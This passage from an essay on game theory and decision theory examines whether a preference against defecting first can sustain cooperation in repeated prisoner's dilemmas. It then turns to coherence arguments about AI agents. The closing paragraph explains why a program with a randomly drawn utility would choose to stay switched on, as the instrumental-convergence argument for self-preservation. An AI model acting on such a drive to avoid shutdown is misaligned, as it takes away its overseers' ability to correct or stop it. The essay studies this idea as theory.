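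Count (a) still needs one. If the last round was (C,C), the history may be clean, or Ben may have defected long ago and the players may have since gone back to cooperating. The reward for defecting on him should be 1 in one case and 5 in the other. But if the screen also showed the round number and both players' total scores, even this norm would need nothing more. A round of mutual cooperation gives the players 6 points in total, and any other round gives them 5 or 2, so their scores add up to six times the number of completed rounds only if nobody has defected.

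Whether a Markov reward can express a norm therefore depends on what the agent observes as well as on how the norm is worded. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares formal languages for goals and classes temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward. Temporal logic is a language for statements about the order of events, and reward machines often implement it. The classification is right if the observations are fixed, but a designer who can add the machine's state to them can get the same result with a Markov reward.

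### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues hold the observations fixed and ask which tasks a Markov reward can express. A policy, in their sense, gives one action for each situation and has no further memory. They consider three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories. For each of these, they prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. (Abel and Ho's informal version, which finds such a task in every finite environment, is too strong. If only one action is ever available, there is only one policy, and any reward makes it the best.)

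"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an example with two situations and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each situation. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each situation, so the policies that take the same action in both situations are optimal too. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the program observes only its position. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

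More memory helps here too. On the grid, recording the direction of the first move would be enough. Bowling and colleagues show that the task with two situations violates their fifth axiom, and report that Abel and others later resolved it by constructing a richer state. They find another of the 2021 counterexamples less convincing. In it, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a situation that the program never reaches. Both policies produce the same history, so nobody whose preferences are over histories could prefer one to the other. That logic seems right to me, whatever one thinks of the axiom.

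Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some sets could not be expressed with a Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like norms, however, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a designer would face a task that can't be expressed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the 2021 theorem rests on counterexamples and doesn't give necessary and sufficient conditions. It derives such conditions for some classes of task, including those with several objectives and those sensitive to risk.

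For a given environment, a designer can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The result can depend on Ben's strategy, because he is part of the environment. Suppose that Anna sees the round number and that Ben always defects. The history is then clean only in round one, so the designer can subtract 4 from her reward for defecting in round one and nothing afterwards, and needs no bit. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that simpler rewards may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

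The same reward would be wrong if Ben started by cooperating, because Anna could then cooperate in round one and defect first in round two without being penalized. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that several environments can each have a Markov reward that works even when no single Markov reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know whom Anna will play against is therefore better off keeping the bit.

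## What do history-based preferences add to cooperation that self-interest with memory does not?

Two players who care only about their own points can cooperate throughout a game if they remember past moves and never know which round is the last. A preference such as "do not defect first" can therefore add something only where such cooperation fails or is fragile.

### Cooperation without any norm

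Let the game continue after each round with probability *p*, and suppose that a selfish Anna and a selfish Ben both play grim trigger. While both cooperate, Anna expects 3 points now, 3*p* from the next round, 3*p*² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *p*). If she defects, she gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

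3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*

which means that *p* must be at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher *p*, because Anna has a better way to exploit it than defecting for ever. She can defect, cooperate for one round while Ben retaliates, and then defect again. This gives her 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − *p*²). Steady cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + *p*) ≥ 5, so *p* must be at least 2/3. More complicated plans don't need checking, because Ben reacts only to her last move.

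When *p* is above 2/3, tit-for-tat has a different weakness. Suppose *p* = 0.9 and Ben defects once. If Anna retaliates, she starts a feud worth about 26.3 points to her, but if she overlooks the defection she can expect 30, so she would rather not carry out her threat. Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if each is still a best reply to the other after every possible history, including those the players never expect to reach. Grim trigger passes this test, because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect for ever. Tit-for-tat generally fails it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

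Mutual cooperation is only one of many patterns of play that selfish players can sustain. According to the folk theorem, if both players see every move correctly and *p* is close enough to 1, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any average payoffs that some mixture of the four outcomes could produce, as long as each player gets more than the 1 point per round that always defecting guarantees.

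Some of these equilibria are very unfair. Suppose Anna defects every second round while Ben always cooperates, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. Anna averages 4 points per round and Ben averages 1.5. At *p* = 0.9 this is an equilibrium, because Ben would earn less by breaking the pattern than by accepting it. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that selfish players can cooperate but gives no reason to expect it.

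### When the players know the last round

If both players know that round ten is the last, backward induction removes every threat that could keep two selfish players cooperating, and in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium both defect throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Becker and Cudd with observing that the argument can start even without a certain end, as soon as the players know that the chance of another round will eventually fall low enough and stay there.

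The players must also remain certain that the other is selfish, whatever happens. In round ten, Ben must expect Anna to defect even if she has cooperated nine times in a row, which a player who followed the argument would never have done. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions undermine themselves. If Anna can make Ben doubt her rationality by cooperating early, and both then do better, it is hard to see why a rational Anna would start by defecting.

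Small changes to what the players know can also restore cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* presents a model in which a very slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough, without any player needing a norm. (Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.)

A fixed end does not rule out every kind of reciprocity either. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step game between AI agents. Agent A can first give up 0.1 to give agent B a benefit of 1, and B can then give A a benefit of 9 without losing anything. If B's strategy may depend on what A did, there is an equilibrium in which both help, with expected payoffs of 8.9 for A and 6 for B. If B's strategy may depend only on the current state, which does not record A's move, B never gets more than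 5 in the deterministic equilibria that Lu and colleagues found. B is willing to help at the known last step only because its own payoff is the same either way. If helping reduced B's payoff at all, a selfish B would refuse, and A would have no reason to help first.

### When both players hold the norm

Now let both players subtract λ from their points for defecting on a clean history, and let this be common knowledge between them. In a clean round ten, if Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − λ by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − λ by defecting. Once λ is greater than 2, she does better by cooperating either way, and so does Ben. (Whether players with these utilities are still in a prisoner's dilemma is a separate question.)

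In earlier rounds they also have to consider the future. If the history stays clean, both will cooperate to the end and get 3 per round. After a defection, the norm no longer restrains anyone, so both defect to the end and get 1 per round. Suppose *k* rounds remain after this one. If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 + 3*k* by cooperating and 5 − λ + *k* by defecting. If Ben defects, both will defect in later rounds whatever Anna does now, so she gets *k* by cooperating and 1 − λ + *k* by defecting. If *k* is at least 1, any λ above 1 makes cooperation better in both cases.

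So when λ is above 2, cooperating is the better move in every clean round, and each player earns 30 points over ten rounds instead of 10. Backward induction still applies, but it now starts from a last round in which both players cooperate, and it leads to cooperation in every earlier round.

The norm also helps in open-ended games that are likely to end soon. With a penalty, the condition for grim trigger becomes

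3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 − λ + *p*/(1 − *p*)

which, for λ below 2, requires *p* to be at least (2 − λ)/(4 − λ). A penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to zero. At *p* = 0.9, on the other hand, selfish players could already get everything that mutual cooperation has to offer, so the norm doesn't raise the best payoffs they can reach.

The norm does rule out some bad equilibria. With λ = 4, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round no matter what. If Anna expects that from Ben, she gets 0 in round one by cooperating and −3 by defecting, and her later payoffs are the same. But other bad equilibria remain. In one, both players defect in round one and cooperate from then on, and if either fails to defect in round one, both defect for ever. At *p* = 0.9, following this plan is worth −3 + 27 = 24 to Anna, while cooperating in round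 one is worth only 9. The norm applies only to the first defection, so after that the players are in an ordinary repeated game, where the folk theorem applies.

### When only one player holds the norm

Suppose Anna holds the norm with λ = 4, Ben is selfish, and both facts are common knowledge. If the history is still clean in round ten, Anna cooperates even though she knows Ben will defect, because cooperating gives her 0 and defecting would give her 1 − 4 = −3. Ben therefore gets 5 in that round, but he would get only 1 if the history were not clean.

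This gives Ben a reason to cooperate until then. Cooperating in round nine gets him 3 + 5 = 8 points from the last two rounds, while defecting gets him 5 + 1 = 6. Defecting earlier would lose him even more. So Ben cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, which gives Anna 27 points and Ben 32.

Anna can foresee this, and round nine is where it tempts her most. If she defects first in round nine, she gets 5 points in that round and 1 in round ten, minus the penalty. If she cooperates, she gets 3 and then 0. So she cooperates only if λ is greater than

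5 + 1 − 3 − 0 = 3.

In round eight she already has a safe 3 points from round nine to lose, and any λ above 1 is enough.

If the norm is slightly too weak, far more than one or two rounds of cooperation are lost. With λ = 2.5, which would be strong enough if Ben also held the norm, Anna wants to defect in round nine if she is sure that Ben will cooperate, and Ben wants to cooperate only if he thinks Anna is likely enough to do the same. No pair of definite choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players randomise, with Anna cooperating with probability 1/3 and Ben with probability 3/4. A clean history at the start of round nine is then worth only 3⅓ points to Ben. In round eight he can get 3 + 3⅓ by cooperating or 5 + 2 by defecting, so he defects.

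Because Anna expects to be exploited in round eight, she is as tempted to defect in round seven as she was in round nine. The pattern repeats back to the start, so someone defects in round one or two. Ben's expected total falls from 32 to 11⅓.

The norm's dependence on memory also matters. If Anna instead had a penalty of 4 for every defection, whatever had happened before, she would never defect. A selfish Ben who knew this would then defect in all ten rounds.

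| Anna | Ben | Anna's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 10 | 10 |
| Will not defect first (λ = 4) | Selfish | 27 | 32 |
| Will not defect first (λ = 4) | Will not defect first (λ = 4) | 30 | 30 |
| Will never defect | Selfish | 0 | 50 |

In the second row, Ben exploits Anna in the last round and always finishes ahead of her, but she still gets 17 points more than she would have if she had been selfish and he had known it. By following the norm, she gives up only the one point she could have gained by defecting in round ten, and Ben cooperates in the other nine rounds because of it.

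### When others cannot tell

All of this, including the 17 points Anna gains from her preference, depends on Ben's knowing about it. If he wrongly takes her for a selfish player and expects her to defect in every round, he defects in round one. Even if she expects this, she cooperates in that round, because 0 is better than −3, and gets 1 point in each of the other nine. She ends with 9 points, one fewer than if she had been selfish.

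The philosopher David Gauthier calls players transparent if others can see their intentions completely. People are not fully transparent, but we predict each other's behaviour well enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls us at least "translucent". Gauthier recommends cooperating with anyone who would cooperate if you did, and defecting otherwise. But even if Ben can see what Anna intends, the entry notes, he may have no reason to expect her to carry it out when she would gain by ignoring it. The norm penalty solves that part of the problem, because Anna still prefers to cooperate when round ten comes, but she also has to convince Ben that she has the penalty. Peter Danielson instead treats the players as computer programs that can read and run one another's code.

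Ben doesn't have to be certain, however. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players are in fact selfish, but Ben thinks there is a probability *q* that Anna is a tit-for-tat player.

With two rounds to play, a selfish Anna defects in both, since nothing she does can stop Ben from defecting in the second. If Ben cooperates once and then defects, he gets 8 points against a tit-for-tat Anna and 1 against a selfish one, or 1 + 7*q* on average, where *q* is the probability that Anna plays tit-for-tat. If he defects twice, he gets 6 against a tit-for-tat Anna and 2 against a selfish one, or 2 + 4*q* on average. He therefore starts by cooperating if *q* is above 1/3.

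In longer games a selfish Anna has a reason to pretend. The argument by Kreps and colleagues goes roughly as follows, with their payoffs converted into the points used here:

- If it becomes common knowledge that Anna is selfish, backward induction applies, and both players get 1 point per round from then on. She gives herself away by making any move that a tit-for-tat player would not make.
- With *n* rounds left, Ben can cooperate until Anna defects and then defect for ever. He gets 3*n* points if she plays tit-for-tat and at least *n* − 1 if she is selfish. On average this is at least 2*qn* − 1 points more than he would get from mutual defection.
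- If a selfish Anna copies tit-for-tat, she never ends up more than 5 points behind Ben. So the value of keeping up the pretence also grows with *n*.
- By defecting on Ben she gets at most 4 points more than mutual defection would give her, once, and the pretence is over.

With enough rounds left, the growing benefit must outweigh the fixed one. For these payoffs, a selfish Anna plays exactly like a tit-for-tat player whenever more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on *q* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we also exclude any equilibrium when another is better for one player and no worse for the other, nobody defects while more than 6/*q* + 3 rounds remain. When *q* is 10 per cent, that is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players cooperate for at least the first 937.

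These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, the formula allows defections in the last ten rounds even if Ben is certain that he faces a tit-for-tat player, although he would then defect only in the last one. The limits are uninformative for a game of ten rounds with a small *q*.

The doubt can be very indirect. Even if Ben knows that Anna is selfish, she has a reason to keep pretending otherwise if she isn't sure that he knows. Ben then pretends to believe her, because he gains from the cooperation too. Cooperating until near the end remains rational as long as Anna's selfishness is not common knowledge.

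So in a long game, selfish players can get most of the benefit of a history-based preference merely because one of them might have it. Kreps and colleagues note, however, that no payoffs for single rounds, added up over the game, would lead Anna to play tit-for-tat in the way Ben suspects. She would need payoffs that "cut across stages". They suggest modelling the Anna whom Ben suspects he may be facing as a player whose payoffs make tit-for-tat her best strategy whatever he does. This amounts to a large penalty under count (c), for departing from tit-for-tat.

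They also considered doubts about single-round payoffs. Suppose Ben suspects only that Anna prefers cooperating to defecting when he cooperates. If everyone knows that Ben himself is selfish, this suspicion doesn't lead to cooperation. He will defect in the last round, so she will too, and the usual backward induction then rules out cooperation in the earlier rounds. If each suspects the other of enjoying mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to, and there are other equilibria in which long-run cooperation never starts. Cooperation with a selfish Ben is easier to sustain if Anna might be someone who won't defect first, because she would then cooperate as long as neither has defected, even when she expects him to defect, and could still punish him afterwards.

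In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in an experiment and judged it a good predictor of the subjects' behaviour.

### An experiment with two periods

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied the shortest game in which a reputation could matter, a prisoner's dilemma played twice with the same partner. Each of 110 students at the University of Wisconsin played it with twenty different partners, for 1,100 games in total. In each period, a player could either take *x* points or give the partner 3*x*. Taking is defecting, and it always earns a player *x* points more than giving. The values of *x* in the two periods added up to 10, and the computer varied how much of this total fell in the second period.

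In the games with something at stake in both periods, the students cooperated 44 per cent of the time in the first period and 20 per cent in the second. Cooperation in the first period rose with the share of the stakes in the second, from 13 per cent when the second period carried none of the stakes to 78 per cent when it carried nine tenths. The pairs earned most when the second period carried about 60 per cent of the stakes, about 33 points between them, compared with about 25 when all the stakes were in one period.

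The simplest version of the model by Kreps and colleagues, with only selfish players and tit-for-tat players, does not predict this gradual increase. As Andreoni and Samuelson explain, it predicts that all the selfish players will defect in the first period when the second-period stakes are low, and that all will cooperate once those stakes pass a threshold. A model in which people differ by degrees in how much they like to cooperate fits the data better.

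The best evidence on the norm against defecting first comes from games in which both players cooperated in the first period. In 232 of these games, something was at stake in both periods. Both players cooperated again in only 26 of the 232, and both defected in 127. Of the 464 choices that students made in the last period of these games, 28 per cent were to cooperate. So most students either did not hold the norm or held it too weakly to give up the money.

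The partner's first-period choice still made a difference. Among students who had cooperated in the first period while their partner defected, only 15 per cent cooperated in the second. The real effect may be larger than the gap between these two figures, because mutual cooperation in the first period was most common when the second-period stakes were high, and students cooperated least in the second period when those stakes were high.

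A fixed norm penalty would explain part of this last pattern. Many people may be willing to give up 1 point to keep the norm, but few will give up 9. Second-period cooperation did fall from 38 per cent to 8 per cent between those two cases. Andreoni and Samuelson assume in their model that the taste for cooperation grows in proportion to the money involved, so this result counts against that assumption. But the effect isn't specific to the norm, since students were also more willing to cooperate for small stakes after both players had defected.

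The experiment also does not show that the students' utilities depended on the past. In Andreoni and Samuelson's model, people care only about what happens within each period, and they like cooperating more when the partner is likely to cooperate too. The first period matters because they learn from it what sort of partner they have. A student who cooperates after mutual cooperation might be unwilling to defect first or might have become more optimistic about the partner, and would make the same moves either way.

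### Would such preferences survive?

Economists who study the evolution of preferences assume that people act on their preferences, but that material payoffs determine which preferences spread, because those who earn more have more children or more imitators. Whether a norm such as Anna's can survive in this setting depends largely on whether other people can tell who holds it.

Suppose first that they can, and that people meet at random to play the ten-round game with λ = 4. Either type spreads when it is rare, because a lone norm-holder among selfish players earns 27 points while the others earn 10, and a lone selfish player among norm-holders earns 32 while the others earn 30. If a share *s* of the population holds the norm, norm-holders average 27 + 3*s* points and selfish players average 10 + 22*s*. These averages are equal at *s* = 17/19, so the population settles at about 89 per cent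 norm-holders.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue much more generally that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's real payoffs will make her better off by changing how others treat her. They argue that this defeats the appeal to evolution that many economists use to justify assuming that people maximise their own payoffs.

A selfish player who could pass for a norm-holder would do better than a norm-holder against either kind of opponent. The imitator would get 32 points from a norm-holder by defecting in round ten, and 30 from a selfish player by defecting in round nine. So the norm needs visible signs, such as a reputation or an honest face, and those signs have to be hard to fake.

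If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, evolution favours self-interest over the norm. A selfish player picks whichever strategy earns the most points against the population. A norm-holder faces the same population, which treats her the same way, so she can't earn more, and she earns less whenever the norm makes her give up points. Ok and Vega-Redondo in 2001, and Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in 2007, proved versions of this result for people who meet at random and keep their preferences private.

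The norm might take a long time to disappear, because while at least half of the population holds it, a selfish player who can't tell whom she is facing outscores a norm-holder by at most 2 points in about 30. She does best to cooperate until round ten and then defect, since she has a good chance of facing a norm-holder, who will still cooperate in that round. She then gets 32 points against a norm-holder, where a norm-holder would get 30, and 28 against another selfish player, where a norm-holder would get 27.

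Computer simulations by Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, produced similar results, although they followed competing strategies instead of preferences. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploited it and it died out. Nachbar also found that Axelrod's well-known simulation was more favorable to cooperation because it allowed only a limited set of strategies, among which pure defection was not an equilibrium.

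Real populations probably fall between the two extremes. People often know something about those they deal with, and they don't meet at random. If norm-holders meet one another more often than they would by chance, they can prosper even if they can't recognise each other. Larry Samuelson argued in 2001 that theories of this kind should explain how visible preferences are instead of assuming it. That seems right, because selfish people gain by looking like norm-holders and norm-holders gain by being able to prove that they are, so evolution would change how visible preferences are.

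## If any behaviour fits some utility over histories, does the claim say anything?

There are two objections to explaining cooperation by a norm in the players' utility. The first is that players who hold the norm no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, so the explanation doesn't show why people cooperate in one. The second is that any behaviour maximises some utility over histories, so we learn nothing about Anna from being told that she has such a utility.

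### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose Anna and Ben both hold the norm against defecting first, with λ = 4, and reach the last round with a clean history. If we write down their utilities for this round instead of their points, with Anna's first, we get:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Anna defects | 1, 0 | −3, −3 |

Each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by defecting, so this isn't one.

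The economist Ken Binmore makes this complaint about attempts to show that rational players would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. He follows the economists' convention of inferring preferences from choices. Under that convention, the 5 and the 3 in Anna's original table mean only that she would defect if she knew Ben was cooperating, and the 1 and the 0 mean only that she would defect if she knew he was defecting. It follows almost by definition that she defects when she doesn't know what he will do. If she cooperates, the numbers in the table are wrong.

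Schwarz extends the complaint to repeated play. In his example, two players play 100 rounds and get $10 each for mutual cooperation and $5 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator nothing. Against a tit-for-tat player, someone can earn $1,005 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, but only $510 by always defecting. A player who wants to maximize her money and is convinced that her opponent plays tit-for-tat should therefore cooperate in round one. In a true dilemma, where the numbers measure everything she cares about, she should defect whatever she believes about her opponent, so round one is not a true dilemma. Schwarz concludes that an iterated game worth studying is never a series of true dilemmas.

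All of this seems correct, and it isn't a problem for the norm as long as we distinguish material payoffs from utility. The points form a dilemma whoever is playing. We want to know what people who face those points will do, given what they care about, and part of the answer may well be that they aren't in a true dilemma. Schwarz doesn't object to stipulating that the players care only about their total money, as long as the stipulation is explicit. A norm penalty is another stipulation of the same kind.

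The objection also gives no reason to prefer self-interest over norms as an explanation of cooperation, because by Schwarz's standard, selfish players who cooperate for fear of retaliation aren't in a series of true dilemmas either.

Even with the norm, Anna and Ben can face a true prisoner's dilemma. If either has defected before the last round, their utilities in that round are just their points again.

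But Binmore's convention leads to a harder problem. If utilities only record choices, then "Anna cooperates because she minds defecting first" is just a roundabout way of saying that she cooperates.

### A utility for every behaviour

The second objection comes from a dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that sufficiently optimised agents would look to us like maximisers of expected utility, because optimisation should remove the waste involved in behaving any other way. Rohin Shah replied that every agent can be described as maximising expected utility.

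Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's construction with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The construction assigns the creature a utility of 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. A situation here means the entire history of the world so far. The creature therefore maximises its utility by twitching.

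The construction also works in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Anna tosses a coin ten times before a ten-round game and plays the result, C, D, D, C, D, C, C, C, D, C, regardless of what Ben does. We give utility 1 to the 1,024 histories, out of 1,048,576, in which Anna makes exactly these moves, and 0 to the rest. She then gets 1 for certain, and no other strategy could get her more. If her strategy reacts to Ben, we instead give utility 1 to the histories in which all her moves follow that strategy. Tit-for-tat, its exact opposite, and "defect in prime-numbered rounds" all maximise some utility over histories.

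(A single wrong move has to bring the utility of the whole history down to 0. If Anna instead collected 1 for each right move, and a wrong move could make the game last longer, she might gain by making one.)

An even simpler trick is to give every history the same utility. Anna is then indifferent between all histories, so anything she does is optimal.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that Shah misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals.

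### The round trip

Perhaps we could avoid the problem by ranking something other than histories. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo compares two definitions of coherent behaviour. Under the first, the outcomes are states of the world at a single moment. An agent's choices are coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the best prospects, where a state's prospects are its own value plus the value the agent can expect by acting optimally from there. Past events matter only as evidence about the present and the future.

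Under the second definition, outcomes are complete histories of the universe, and choices are coherent if they fit some utility function over those histories. Shah's construction provides such a function for any behaviour.

Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in, she has wasted $150, because she could have stayed where she was. If she cares about histories, she may have wanted the trip. Grace makes the same point about someone who flies to Paris and then home, since nobody thinks the airline has swindled that person.

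Defining preferences over states instead of histories does not really solve the problem. As Ngo notes, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since she is a little older and remembers the journey. If such differences count, no sequence of choices can be incoherent under the first definition either. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later has not contradicted himself, because the second time he would have both the ice cream and a memory of refusing it. We ordinarily ignore these details, but no theorem requires us to. Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use Shah's notion of goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement.

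So the triviality arises whenever we place no limit on which differences between outcomes an agent may care about, whether or not those outcomes are histories.

### Money pumps

Philosophers usually defend the axioms of expected utility with stories about people who violate them and lose money. Johan Gustafsson gives an example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A dean can offer an academic three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She starts with an offer of A. She prefers C to A because it pays much more, but she prefers B to C and A to B because each has more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean charges her $20 for each switch, from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. She has then paid $60 for the contract she started with, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

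A victim who knows the dean's whole scheme in advance would not fall for this version. She can see that accepting the second trade will lead her to accept the third, so she stops after the first and keeps C. Gustafsson therefore uses a version that works even on people who look ahead. She holds A, and the dean will make her up to three offers:

1. She can pay a small fee and keep A, which ends the matter.
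2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, which also ends the matter.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C or keep A for nothing.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she pays it, although the dean would have let her keep A for free.

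This reasoning depends on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. On this principle, whether an option is rational at some point in a sequence of choices depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. For instance, the two offers she has already turned down make no difference to what is rational at the third.

### Does the norm violate Decision-Tree Separability?

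At first sight, the claim does have content, because of the same reversal that violated weak separability. In the last round of a two-round game, when Ben is sure to cooperate, Anna cooperates after (C,C) and defects after (C,D), although the points she can still get are the same after either history.

But Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of everything that the person cares about. Anna cares about who defected first, so her final outcomes can't be just points. If we take them to be complete histories, the outcomes she can reach after (C,C) differ from those she can reach after (C,D), and she may rank them differently without violating the principle. Her choices still depend only on the outcomes ahead of her.

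Nobody can money-pump such an Anna. The utility of each complete history stays fixed as the game goes on, so a plan that is best at the start is still best at every later point it leads her to. When a selfish Ben exploits her in round ten, she loses points but still prefers this history to any she could have brought about by defecting first.

This answer may seem too easy, because the academic could use it too. She could say that she dislikes "paying for A when I could have kept it for free" and treat that as a separate outcome. Gustafsson rules this out by adding the principle that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or avoided a money pump. By the time the academic chooses, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this principle goes beyond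 purely formal decision theory, which sets no such limits on what people may want.

One of Gustafsson's own examples suggests that it is rational to care about having defected first. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home when those two are the only options, because staying at home would then be cowardly. Gustafsson allows "not being a coward" to be part of the outcome, even though whether the person is a coward depends on what else he could have done. Minding that one started a fight seems at least as reasonable as minding that one was a coward, and it concerns something that really happened to Ben. A strict believer in letting bygones be bygones could still object, but he would also have to call it irrational to keep a promise or repay a favour for its own sake, and I would rather reject his principle than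 accept that.

Other uses of memory do conflict with separability. Suppose Anna can't compare an apple with an orange, and still can't if either one comes with a penny less. She might swap her apple for an orange and then swap the orange for an apple minus a penny. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with an apple and one penny less than she started with. She could avoid this with a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Her choice between the orange and the apple minus a penny would then depend on an apple that is no longer on offer. Gustafsson denies that rationality requires her to keep to an earlier plan in such cases, because the reason for the plan disappeared with the option. The norm against defecting first needs no such rule, since Anna's ranking of the histories still open to her is enough.

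An agent with an absolute ban on defecting first is easier to exploit than one with a finite penalty. Under the ban, Anna would pay a fixed price to remove any risk of breaking the norm, however small. Gustafsson argues against such preferences by describing an exploiter who collects a fixed payment in return for almost nothing. He concedes that this is only "almost a money-pump argument" and perhaps less convincing than the others.

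### Do complete histories leave decision theory any content?

A sceptic could grant all of this and still wonder what decision theory is about if preferences concern complete histories. Nobody ever chooses between two complete histories of the universe or has ready opinions about them. We would have to derive such opinions from our preferences about the events within each history, which are the preferences we actually use. The money pump argument also seems to lose its force, because the victim can always reply that she wanted exactly that sequence of trades. Decision theory would then be left with only a ranking of unexplained items, and perhaps an argument about whether the ranking has to be transitive.

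The best reply is that the claim has content because people are indifferent to almost every detail of a history. Suppose Carl likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. His preferences depend on the date, but he gets what he pays for and nobody is exploiting him.

Suppose Carl prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green for next Monday. He holds a ticket for a red shirt. He trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. He can't say he enjoyed the trading, because he cares only about his money and which shirt he wears on which day. So a money pump can work against someone with preferences over histories, as long as the trades themselves don't matter to him.

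The sceptic is right about agents who might care about anything. But Anna distinguishes between a million histories by only two facts, her total points and whether she defected first, so her preferences could contradict each other in many ways. For example, they would be inconsistent if she preferred 30 points without defecting first to 32 points with defecting first, those 32 points to 29 without defecting first, and those 29 to the original 30.

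### What could make a utility informative?

Grace thinks Shah's argument confuses behaviour that an observer could describe as coherent with behaviour that really is coherent. She sees preferences as features inside the agent that its behaviour has to match. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave the same way, but the second couple will probably settle their quarrel and drive off.

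Her other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits this sequence perfectly. But suppose the program has a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it has a reason to change, because it is giving away money for nothing.

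On this view, "Anna minds defecting first" is true if something in her keeps track of who defected first and weighs that against points. A utility built by Shah's method describes nothing in her. I think this view is right about what the claim means, although Grace admits that it isn't clear when an internal mechanism counts as a preference. In practice, we can also rarely look inside an agent to check.

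Grace adds that a theory can be informative without ruling anything out, because it may still imply that some behaviour is more likely. If agents tend to correct wasteful inconsistencies, we should expect fewer such inconsistencies. It is unclear how strong this tendency is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to bother, want to avoid the loss, and be able to change its own preferences.

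Even the appeal to probability fails if we treat all utilities over histories as equally likely. Suppose a program can switch itself off or stay on, and then presses one of three buttons. If it is on, the buttons turn a screen red, green or blue. If it is off, they do nothing and the screen stays blank. If we draw a utility at random for each of the four final states (blank, red, green and blue), staying on is the better choice three times out of four, because it keeps more possibilities open. This is why many people expect agents with very different goals to share instrumental goals, such as survival, which they want as a means to something else.

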